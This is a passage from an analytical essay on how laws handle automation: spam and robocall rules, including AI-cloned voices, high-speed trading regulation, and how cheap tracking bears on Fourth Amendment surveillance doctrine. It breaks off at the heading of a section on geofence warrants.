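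Payment processing turned out to be the most promising place to act against spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced everything a spammer needs to complete a sale, including web addresses, servers, a bank to take card payments and someone to ship the goods. They collected close to a billion links from spam over three months, identified the sales organizations behind them, and placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank willing to process the sales takes days or weeks, and few are available.

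Companies whose products were counterfeited used this weakness. They bought the fakes, identified the bank that took the payment and complained to the card networks, which could fine the bank or make it close the seller's account. McCoy and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed two years of these efforts and found that they hurt sellers, particularly those of pirated software. Some sellers began screening their customers for investigators and turned away real buyers as well.

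This pressure came from the card networks' contracts and the rights of trademark owners, and had little to do with CAN-SPAM. It works only on spammers who sell something by card. A fraudster who wants a password or payment in gift cards does not need a merchant account.

### Two triggers in the telephone act

The telephone act gives the recipient more power. In 1991 the U.S. Congress prohibited most calls to cellphones made with an automatic telephone dialling system, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the person called had agreed or there was an emergency. For home lines, the rule covers only calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The person called can sue for $500 per violation (U.S. Code, 1999), and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

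Because the act sets damages per call, a company that makes 100,000 unlawful calls faces $50 million at the basic rate, and splitting the calls among several accounts would not reduce the total. The damages are large enough that the act now leads to thousands of class actions a year. But like CAN-SPAM's penalties, they deter only callers who can be found and have money to lose.

Congress defined the dialling machine precisely, as one that could store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Such machines were a real danger in 1991, because one dialling at random could reach an emergency line, and one dialling in sequence could occupy every line of a hospital whose numbers ran in order. Marketers later acquired databases of customers' numbers and had less reason to dial at random.

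The definition reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid sued after he kept getting texts from Facebook about logins to an account he had never opened and could not get them to stop. Facebook's system had stored his number and texted it automatically, but had not used a number generator. Duguid argued that the definition covered any machine that stored numbers and dialled them automatically. The justices unanimously ruled for Facebook. They reasoned that the number-generator requirement applied to storing numbers as well as producing them, and that Duguid's reading would make virtually every modern cellphone an illegal dialler.

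Duguid had also warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", likely to become outdated quickly. The Court answered that this might be so, but it could not rewrite the statute to update it. A company could therefore automatically call or text a million numbers from a list without using a dialler in the legal sense. The Court could choose a definition that covered little current equipment or one that covered nearly every phone, but only Congress could write a better one.

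### The cloned Biden calls

The rule about voices was tested three years later, in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with AI.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, had already asked for comments in November 2023 on how the act applied to AI. On 8 February 2024 it announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act. The act does not define "artificial", but the FCC reasoned that the word covers a cloned voice because no live person is speaking to the person called. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*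 explains that a caller who uses such a voice therefore needs prior consent and has to say who is responsible for the call. Marketing calls also need written consent and an automated way to opt out.

The New Hampshire calls played a recording, so the act already applied to them without this ruling. It had covered prerecorded voices since 1991, whether a person or a computer produced them. The ruling matters more for an AI agent that holds a conversation, because the agent composes each reply during the call and nothing is prerecorded. The commission rejected in advance any exemption for such agents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes it as saying that the act does not allow "any carve out" for technologies that claim to provide the equivalent of a live agent.

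Kramer's punishment did not depend on the ruling either. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 under a different law, which forbids displaying a false caller ID with intent to cause harm. His calls had shown the number of a local Democratic official. New Hampshire prosecuted him under state laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the vote was not a real primary because the national party had not sanctioned it. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

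Several states have since passed laws on election deepfakes. But the most effective tool in Kramer's case was a rule about false phone numbers, which would have applied equally if he had hired a mimic.

### Who decides what "artificial" means

A week after Kramer's acquittal, the Supreme Court weakened the authority of the FCC's reading of the act. Many federal trial judges had treated the agency's interpretations as binding because the Hobbs Act sends challenges to the agency's orders directly to the appeals courts. In a case about junk faxes, the Court held six to three that a trial judge in a civil enforcement case must interpret the statute at issue independently, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

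A company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC was wrong about "artificial". That argument would be hard to win, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The question may arise in a Texas class action. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports that the plaintiff accuses a law firm and its affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

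The wording of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) fits text messages less clearly than voice calls. The FCC had said for years that texts count as calls, and in January 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, in the western states, agreed in a case against the Republican National Committee (*Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA*, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). But the court also held that a text with a video attached is not a call using a prerecorded voice if the recipient has to press play.

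Other courts have reached the opposite conclusion about a related provision, which lets people sue over repeated "telephone calls" that violate the national do-not-call list. A Georgia court held in February 2026 that texts are not telephone calls under it, and Hogan Lovells' *District Courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not Call claims* connects the spread of such rulings to the Supreme Court's recent decisions on agencies. In August the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and its neighbours, took the same view, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026). The meaning of even an ordinary word such as "call" can therefore become uncertain once people start to communicate in another way.

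The FCC could also make an exception to the rule about voices. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to let political callers reach cellphones with a prerecorded or AI-generated voice without prior consent. The proposal included call limits and opt-outs (Dispute Index, *Political AI robocalls without consent*, 2026). The group's president compared political speech with messages about deliveries and doctor's appointments (Token Runner, *Robocalls Before the Midterms*, 2026). Opponents included the FCC commissioner Anna Gomez and the National Consumer Law Center. Writing for the center, Rouzer warned of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices (*Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026). The FCC took comments until 19 October, but a spokesperson told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the petition.

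The petition would replace consent with a limit on the number of calls. The effect on the person called would depend largely on whose calls count towards the limit. If it applied to each caller separately, twenty groups could call the same voter in one day during a close race, and all of them would be within the limit.

### Why the rule about voices lasted longer

The rule about voices lasted longer partly because it is tied more closely to the practical barrier that automation removed. Telemarketers once had to pay somebody to speak to each household. A recording or synthetic voice removes that cost, so a company that wants to avoid the rule has to hire people again, which restores the barrier. A random number generator only saved callers the trouble of finding a list of numbers. Once lists became cheap, callers could escape the rule about generators at almost no cost by dialing from a list,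 and households received just as many calls.

The recipient of a call can also hear the voice, but can't examine the software that dialled the number. This matters early in a lawsuit, when the plaintiff has not yet seen the company's records. TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas let a case go ahead because the plaintiff had received substantially identical, generic voicemails, some of them cut off mid-sentence. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes another case, in which a court found it enough that three calls with the same vague sales pitch had come at exactly the same time on three separate days.

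The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two rules also differ in precision. Congress defined the dialler in detail but left "artificial" undefined. If it had defined an artificial voice as one played from magnetic tape, that rule would have become outdated too. The FCC also tried for years to stretch the definition of a dialler to cover equipment that called from lists, but the courts eventually rejected this. The FCC's reading of "artificial" has better support in the text, but it is newer, so courts have had less time to reject it.

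The advantage of a feature that people can hear may also be temporary. An AI agent can vary its wording from call to call and give sensible answers to questions, so it need not leave identical voicemails like those that helped the plaintiff in Kansas. The call would still be unlawful without consent, because the FCC's test is whether a live person is speaking, not how the voice sounds. But the person called might never suspect that the caller was a machine, and proving it would require the company's records, as with the dialler.

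The gap is wider for text messages. A California federal court held in 2022 that texts from a chatbot are not an artificial or prerecorded voice, according to the legal news site JD Supra. After the Duguid decision, a system that texts people from a stored list is not an illegal dialler either. A company could therefore have an AI model hold a separate text conversation with each of a million strangers without triggering either restriction. The do-not-call rules might still apply, but courts now disagree about whether people who receive the texts can sue under them.

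Some lawmakers would add a rule that names AI. The QUIET Act, a Senate bill from John Curtis and Richard Blumenthal, would require callers to disclose that they are using AI and would raise the penalties for scams that use it, according to KSL's *Tired of scam calls?*. In 2024 the FCC, in addition to its ruling on voices, proposed specific disclosures for AI calls. Disclosure would help people who have agreed to automated calls from, say, their insurer, and who can no longer hear whether they are talking to a machine. It would do little about fraud, because a scammer impersonating a relative will not disclose the use of AI. Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, argues that under both the bill and the 1991 act as a whole, honest companies bear the cost of complying while scammers ignore the rules. Rupy is a lawyer who represents businesses in this field, but CAN-SPAM's history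 supports him on this point.

### Carriers as a choke point

Every fraudulent call has to pass through a phone company. In 2019 Congress told carriers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for authenticating caller ID, and the FCC required large carriers to have it working on the internet-based parts of their networks by mid-2021. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature, which the carrier at the other end checks. The signature has one of three grades: an A means the first carrier knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

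The system does not examine what the caller says, so it works the same way for a person, a tape or an AI agent. Its weakness is that it depends on the first carrier's honesty and care. Lingo had to pay because it gave the fake Biden calls an A without checking that the customer had any right to the number. Intruders can also break into an honest carrier's systems. Rupy mentions about 45 investigations of calls with false numbers and A grades that came from hacked calling platforms.

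The total number of robocalls has not fallen. When the House debated the law in 2019, Representative Frank Pallone estimated the previous year's total at 47 billion, as reported by thevergetoday.pages.dev. The 2023 total was more than 59 billion, along with 160 billion automated texts, according to *Cortez Masto, Kustoff, Ross Introduce Legislation to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls*, from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto's office. The two estimates may not count the same things, and both include lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders, so they are weak evidence about fraud. A more recent figure, 29.6 billion in 2025, covers only scams and combines calls with texts, so it can't be compared with either total.

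Estimates of the money lost are even less useful. The senator's office put losses from robocall scams in 2023 at $69 billion. *Menendez and Shreve Introduce Legislation to Ban Scam Call Machines* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Rob Menendez, puts losses from scam calls and texts together in 2025 at nearly $2 billion. A 97% drop in two years is implausible, so the figures must come from different methods and can't show whether authentication worked.

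The evidence for action against particular campaigns is better. In 2021 one operation placed more than 5 billion calls about car warranties in three months. The FCC ordered American carriers to act against these calls, and Rupy reports that they fell by 80% within 24 hours. He also credits enforcement with halving calls about holiday and timeshare schemes in 2017, and with a 60% fall in unlawful health insurance calls in 2019. Rupy is an advocate who chose these successes, and two of them date from before the authentication requirement. A fall in one kind of call could also mean that the same people had switched to another script. The car warranty case is still hard to dismiss, because the fall was so fast and followed so directly from the order.

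Such orders rely heavily on an industry group that traces a suspicious call back from carrier to carrier until it finds the customer who placed it. The group says 95% of completed traces in 2022 led to some action, and nearly 70% ended with the carrier warning the caller or cutting them off. Authentication speeds up tracing because each signature shows which carrier vouched for the call. Faster tracing may be the main benefit of authentication, even if people rarely notice the "verified" mark on their phones.

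Scammers have responded with SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards and switch among them. Each call looks as if it comes from an ordinary local phone, and because it starts inside a mobile carrier's own network, it avoids the STIR/SHAKEN checks. Spreading the calls over hundreds of numbers also defeats software that looks for one number making thousands of calls. But Rupy notes that SIM boxes cost more to use, and that scammers may have turned to them because their cheaper calls were no longer getting through. If so, authentication has made each fraudulent call more expensive, even though the total number of robocalls doesn't show it.

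On 2 October 2026 Representatives Rob Menendez and Jefferson Shreve introduced the Stop SIM Box Scams Act, which would ban this hardware. Some states are pressuring the carriers instead. A Florida bill would make them block calls and texts with falsified caller ID and complete the authentication system by July 2027, with penalties of up to $250,000, according to Hoodline's *Florida Senators Launch Crackdown on Spoofed Scam Calls Hammering Seniors* (2026).

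The SIM-box bill names a mechanism, as the 1991 definition of a dialler did, and could become outdated in the same way. Many new phones have no removable card, so if the law described a box full of cards, manufacturers could build one without them. But a SIM box is harder to give up than a random number generator, because it makes a foreign scammer's call look local. It also has to be in the United States, where the police can seize it and arrest whoever looks after it, even if they can't reach the people running the fraud. The carriers have already set up a task force to find these boxes, and their trade association reported a decline in SIM-box calls in March 2025, a year and a half before the bill. A ban would have to improve on that, perhaps by letting the police act against a seller before anyone has placed a call.

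## High-speed trading

Automation mainly reduced the cost of each phone call, but in financial markets it mainly reduced the time each order takes. Traders have always made mistakes and tried to deceive one another, but a colleague or an exchange official could often step in before the damage grew. Computers now place and cancel orders in millionths of a second, so a supervisor who notices something wrong is usually too late to stop it.

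Spoofing is an old deception in which a trader places orders that he means to cancel. A trader who wants to sell ten contracts at a good price might place orders to buy 500 just below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, and he sells to them and cancels his buy orders. Doing this by hand is risky, because somebody may accept the false orders before he can cancel them. A program that cancels within milliseconds removes most of that risk, which had been a practical barrier in Surden's sense. Michael Coscia, the first person an American jury convicted of spoofing, used such a program in 2011 and made about $1.4 million in under three months.

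### The Flash Crash

Honest orders can also do damage at this speed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of the American market collapse of 6 May 2010. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, wrote that account.

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program with a target of selling 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

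High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, first built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Soon they were mostly passing contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades all counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few people wanted to buy.

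By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's system then automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

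Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of individual accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tended to take the last few contracts available at each price just before it moved, which speeds up a fall that has already begun. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the E-mini, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Experts disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

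### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the consequences.

The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

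On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached this server, which kept sending small orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Speed was only part of the problem. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that mentioned the old function, but staff did not usually read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Forty-five minutes is also long enough for a person to disconnect a server if the firm has decided beforehand who may do so and when, but Knight had no such procedure.

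### Defining the fast trader

Germany responded to these risks with a law about the technology, the High-Frequency Trading Act. It took effect on 15 May 2013, according to *Frequently asked questions relating to the High-frequency Trading Act* by BaFin, the German financial regulator. High-frequency traders now need a licence, and everyone who trades on an exchange must mark orders generated by an algorithm. BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* also lists two limits on volume. Traders must keep a reasonable ratio of orders to completed trades, and exchanges must charge extra for excessive use of their systems. Unlike these limits, the licence requires a definition of a fast trader. The original definition included a threshold of more than 75,000 orders a day, according to Global Trading.

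The EU's financial markets directive, MiFID II, has applied similar rules since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets some detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way must notify regulators, test and control their algorithms, and explain them on request.

High-frequency trading is a narrower category with three conditions. The firm must use equipment that minimizes delay, its system must handle individual orders without human intervention, and it must send many messages. The threshold is an average of two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, those rates come to about 61,000 and 122,000 messages.

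A firm that meets this definition needs a licence even if it trades only with its own money. But the *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, found that no firm had needed one for this reason alone, although high-frequency trading made up about 60% of share trading. ESMA explained that fast traders connect directly to the exchanges, and the directive already required a licence for that. The definition's threshold had therefore made no difference to who needed a licence, though it does trigger extra record-keeping. ESMA asked whether to change the threshold, received contradictory suggestions and left it unchanged.

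The wider definition, that of algorithmic trading, came to cover more of the market without being amended. Hardly anyone in the EU traded bonds by algorithm until mid-2019, but within months algorithms handled about 80% of the volume. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls professional trading without algorithms an exception. A rule that names a technology works much like a general rule once nearly everyone uses that technology.

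A small gap remains because firms that trade only by hand do not have to install the controls that the directive's detailed rules require for algorithms. ESMA still expects them to have some way of stopping mistaken orders. A typing error can be as dangerous as a software fault, especially if an algorithm then carries out the order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Prices fell sharply, particularly in the Nordic countries.

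After that crash, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls and found that most firms had them, but their quality varied. ESMA now expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the original order, a check that could have stopped Knight's server.

The directive does not mention AI, and the EU's AI Act does not classify AI trading as high-risk. ESMA applies the existing rules to it. ESMA says a firm that retrains a machine-learning model should consider testing the system again and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large change. It also asks firms to consider AI when setting limits on orders, since some firms now use it to generate the signals on which older trading programs act. The 2014 directive can cover such systems because its drafters described the decisions a computer makes, regardless of how it makes them.

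### Rules about access and conduct

American regulators relied more on general rules. Under the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule applies whether a person or a program created the order. It places the controls at the broker because customers' orders have to pass through one.

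The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed, but it did not prevent the loss. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the agency brought under the rule. That is less than 3% of what the mistake cost the firm, so the loss probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to be careful than the settlement did. But a firm's own losses don't reflect its full effect on others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

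In July 2010, Congress banned spoofing by forbidding futures traders to bid or offer with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. The offence depends on intent, so it covers both Coscia's program and the metals traders at JPMorgan, who placed many of their false orders by hand. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 to settle that case and a related one. Germany, by contrast, named the technology, specifying in its market manipulation rules that certain practices carried out by computer algorithm count as manipulation. BaFin added that it was irrelevant whether the trading was algorithmic or high-frequency.

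Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, also apply regardless of what caused the move. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987 and added pauses for individual stocks within weeks of the Flash Crash.

### The rise and fall of Regulation AT

The CFTC came close to following the European approach. In December 2015 it unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required certain automated traders to register even if they held no customers' money, install prescribed controls, and hand over their source code without a subpoena. Traders and exchanges objected strongly, above all to the demand for source code, and a revised version in 2016 did not satisfy them.

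In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposed Regulation Automated Trading. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the chairman, Heath Tarbert, criticized the proposal's assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He pointed out that people also enter disastrous orders by mistake. He also argued that the proposal's list of controls would have stayed as it was in 2015 while markets changed.

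The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), sets three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The principles cover orders that people type as well as orders from programs.

Commissioner Rostin Behnam objected that the principles required almost nothing new, and the CFTC itself believed that exchanges were already addressing most if not all of the risks. He also thought the wording was so vague that the agency could later interpret it however it liked. He saw the old proposal's unpopular parts as no reason to discard the rest, a fair criticism because the CFTC could have dropped the demand for source code and kept the controls. Groups such as Better Markets, which campaigns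 for stricter financial regulation, added that exchanges have different incentives from a public regulator.

Behnam's example was a surge in messages in the Eurodollar futures market in autumn 2019, when the volume of data reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties and began cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam argued that mandatory limits could have prevented the surge, but the case also supports Tarbert, since the exchange acted without a federal rule about algorithms.

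### Evidence on the two approaches

ESMA concluded in 2021 that the European regime had no fundamental problems and had "overall delivered on its objectives", as the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021) reports. Its review relied heavily on a consultation in which many respondents noted that EU markets had coped well with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Tarbert said much the same about American electronic markets in those months. This evidence does not show that either approach worked better, and the two regimes also overlap, since both ban spoofing, use circuit breakers and require limits on orders before they reach the exchange.

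The evidence for pauses is stronger. In the Flash Crash, the E-mini stopped falling after a five-second pause, although the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. But this was a single event, and the pause did not protect the individual shares that kept falling. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to work out what those funds were worth.

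### Removing the reward for speed

Neither approach changes why firms pay so much to be fast. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers shares at £10.00 and news makes them worth £10.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine rivals try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer loses the race nine times out of ten and has to charge everyone slightly more to cover such losses.

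The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different design in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. The dealer would usually have time to cancel. If not, the rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.05. A trader who is faster by a ten-thousandth of a second would gain an advantage only if the news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, which is one case in a thousand. The rule would apply equally to a person, a simple program and an AI system.

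Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured these races on the London Stock Exchange, using records from 2015 that included failed attempts to trade. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they found about one race a minute in each of the largest stocks. A typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The races cost other investors roughly £50 for every £1 million traded. If London is typical, they would cost investors about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

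Exchanges have little reason to adopt the design voluntarily, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. The design would also do little about mistakes. Knight's server would have sent its unwanted orders to one auction after another, and the firm would still have needed a limit to block them.

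## Tracking people's movements and assembling their data

A detective may follow a suspect along a public street without anyone's permission. Most people were never followed, mainly because it was not worth a detective's time. Automation mostly helped private parties in spam, phone calls and trading, but here it helps the police. In the United States, the main legal restraint on the police is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. It dates from 1791 and names no technology. The amendment restricts a police method only if the method counts as a "search", in which case officers generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Courts have therefore had to decide whether watching someone can become a search because it has become cheap.

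Since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated police conduct as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In 1983 it held that officers had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper hidden in a drum of chloroform to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, since anybody on the road could have seen the car. But the justices added that different principles might apply if the police could one day watch any citizen around the clock.

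The Supreme Court returned to that question in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, but five did so because officers had physically attached something to his property. That reasoning would not cover tracking a phone, which transmits its location without anyone attaching anything.

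Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, relied on the cost of tracking. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, quote his remark that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. That cost was a practical barrier in Surden's sense, and Alito made it the basis of a constitutional right. He accepted short-term tracking on public streets and did not say when tracking becomes too long, except that four weeks surely was. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the five, agreed with him about long-term tracking, so that view had five votes as well.

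### The hourly cost of following a suspect

Bankston and Soltani worked out the figures that Alito didn't give, assuming that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour and that secretly following a car takes five agents in five cars, enough to cover every road the suspect might take.

| Method | Cost per hour, over one day | Cost per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
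| One car with a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

A beeper saves money, but two agents still have to stay within a few miles of the suspect. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour installing it and another hour removing it. The subscription costs $40 a month, and beyond that each extra hour of tracking is almost free. The phone companies' prices date from 2009.

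Cheap tracking also increased the number of people the police could follow. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use when the Court decided *Jones*. To follow that many people by car, it would have needed 15,000 agents on duty day and night, but it employed 13,785.

Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new tracking method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. The rule does not name a device, and it fits the Court's decisions. Tracking a car with a beeper costs a little less than half as much as following it with a five-car team, and the Court did not treat beeper tracking on public roads as a search. Over 28 days, GPS costs about one three-hundredth as much as the beeper, and five justices thought that GPS tracking of that length was a search.

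### How large a fall is enough?

Bankston and Soltani admit that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Any threshold between three and nearly 300 would have separated the two decisions equally well, so we can't work out the right one from the cases. The exact number matters a good deal for shorter tracking. Over a single day, GPS costs about an eleventh as much as the beeper. If fitting and removing either device each took agents 90 minutes instead of an hour, GPS would cost about an eighth as much and the rule would no longer apply, even though the suspect's privacy would be the same.

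The result also depends on which older method a court chooses for comparison. Even with the slower installation, one day of GPS tracking costs about a nineteenth as much as a five-car team. Bankston and Soltani compare each technology with the previous generation, and they place GPS and phone records in the same generation. Otherwise the police could defend phone tracking by arguing that it was not much cheaper than GPS. This approach requires someone to decide where one generation ends and the next begins.

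Gradual change is the bigger difficulty. If the cost of following someone starts at $275 an hour and halves every few years, four halvings bring it to about $17, a sixteenth of the original, without any single step coming close to a tenfold drop. Courts that compare each method only with the one before will never find that a search occurred. AI developers make the same mistake when they compare each new model with the last one. The obvious remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for instance at the last method a court allowed without a warrant, but then a small final saving can make a method unlawful.

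A cost rule with a fixed baseline, such as what it cost to follow a car in 1990, does have one advantage over a rule based on what people expect, because the baseline doesn't change as people get used to cameras. According to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), people get used to being observed, and the law contributes to this by ignoring small encroachments such as one more doorbell camera. A court that asks what people now expect may therefore find that they expect very little privacy.

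Making police work cheaper does not by itself injure anyone, however. A computer can check a stolen car's number plate in a second, which once took a long search through paper files, and hardly anyone would want to require a warrant for that. In the beeper case, the Supreme Court refused to equate efficient policing with unconstitutional policing. Bankston and Soltani reply that they object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits, and that cost should be one factor among several. This is sensible, but the rule then loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

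### Restoring an earlier balance

The rule was an attempt to put a number on a theory that the law professor Orin Kerr published in 2011. Kerr argues that judges adjust Fourth Amendment protection to keep a rough balance between the police and suspects, which he calls equilibrium-adjustment. Courts tighten the rules when a new tool makes the police more powerful and loosen them when one helps criminals. The Supreme Court tightened them in 2001, when it held that pointing a thermal imager at a house was a search. It loosened them in 1925, when it let police search cars without a warrant because a driver could be gone before a judge had signed one. Kerr says judges need not restore the conditions of 1791, since they can use any time before the technology changed as the baseline.

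Paul Ohm, another law professor, thinks this describes the cases well and is mostly a good aim, but he wants judges to measure how far the balance has moved. He suggests that solving a crime should take about as long, on average, as it did in the past. That would replace intuition with evidence, but it would also treat faster detection as a problem to correct, even when the police solve a murder sooner without watching anyone else.

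Ohm also asks what courts should do when a technology helps both sides. A phone reveals its owner's location but also sends encrypted messages that the police can't read. Judges will tighten the rules if they consider only the tracking and loosen them if they consider only the encryption.

Kerr criticized Alito's reasoning in *Jones*. He argued that it depends on what people believe about how often the police use a technique, and that very few people know how often they do. He also used his theory to defend the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business, such as a bank. Ohm, Bankston and Soltani reject that defence. The doctrine dates from the 1970s, when it covered records such as cancelled cheques and lists of dialled numbers. By the 2010s it appeared to cover a record of nearly everywhere a phone's owner had been.

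### A limit on a kind of record

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine that far. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had ordered phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. According to the Court's later decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), *Carpenter* stressed that people carry phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and that phone companies keep these records on everyone. Police can therefore choose a suspect afterwards and look back at that person's movements, whereas with a GPS device they must choose the suspect before they start.

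The warrant requirement in *Carpenter* applies to a kind of record, whether an officer reads it on paper or gives it to an AI system. A statute requiring a warrant for GPS trackers would not have covered these records, because nobody attached a tracker to Carpenter's car. But the decision was not fully technology-neutral, since it concerned records from cell towers. The Court also called the decision narrow and left open whether the police could get less than a week's worth of records without a warrant.

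### The geofence case

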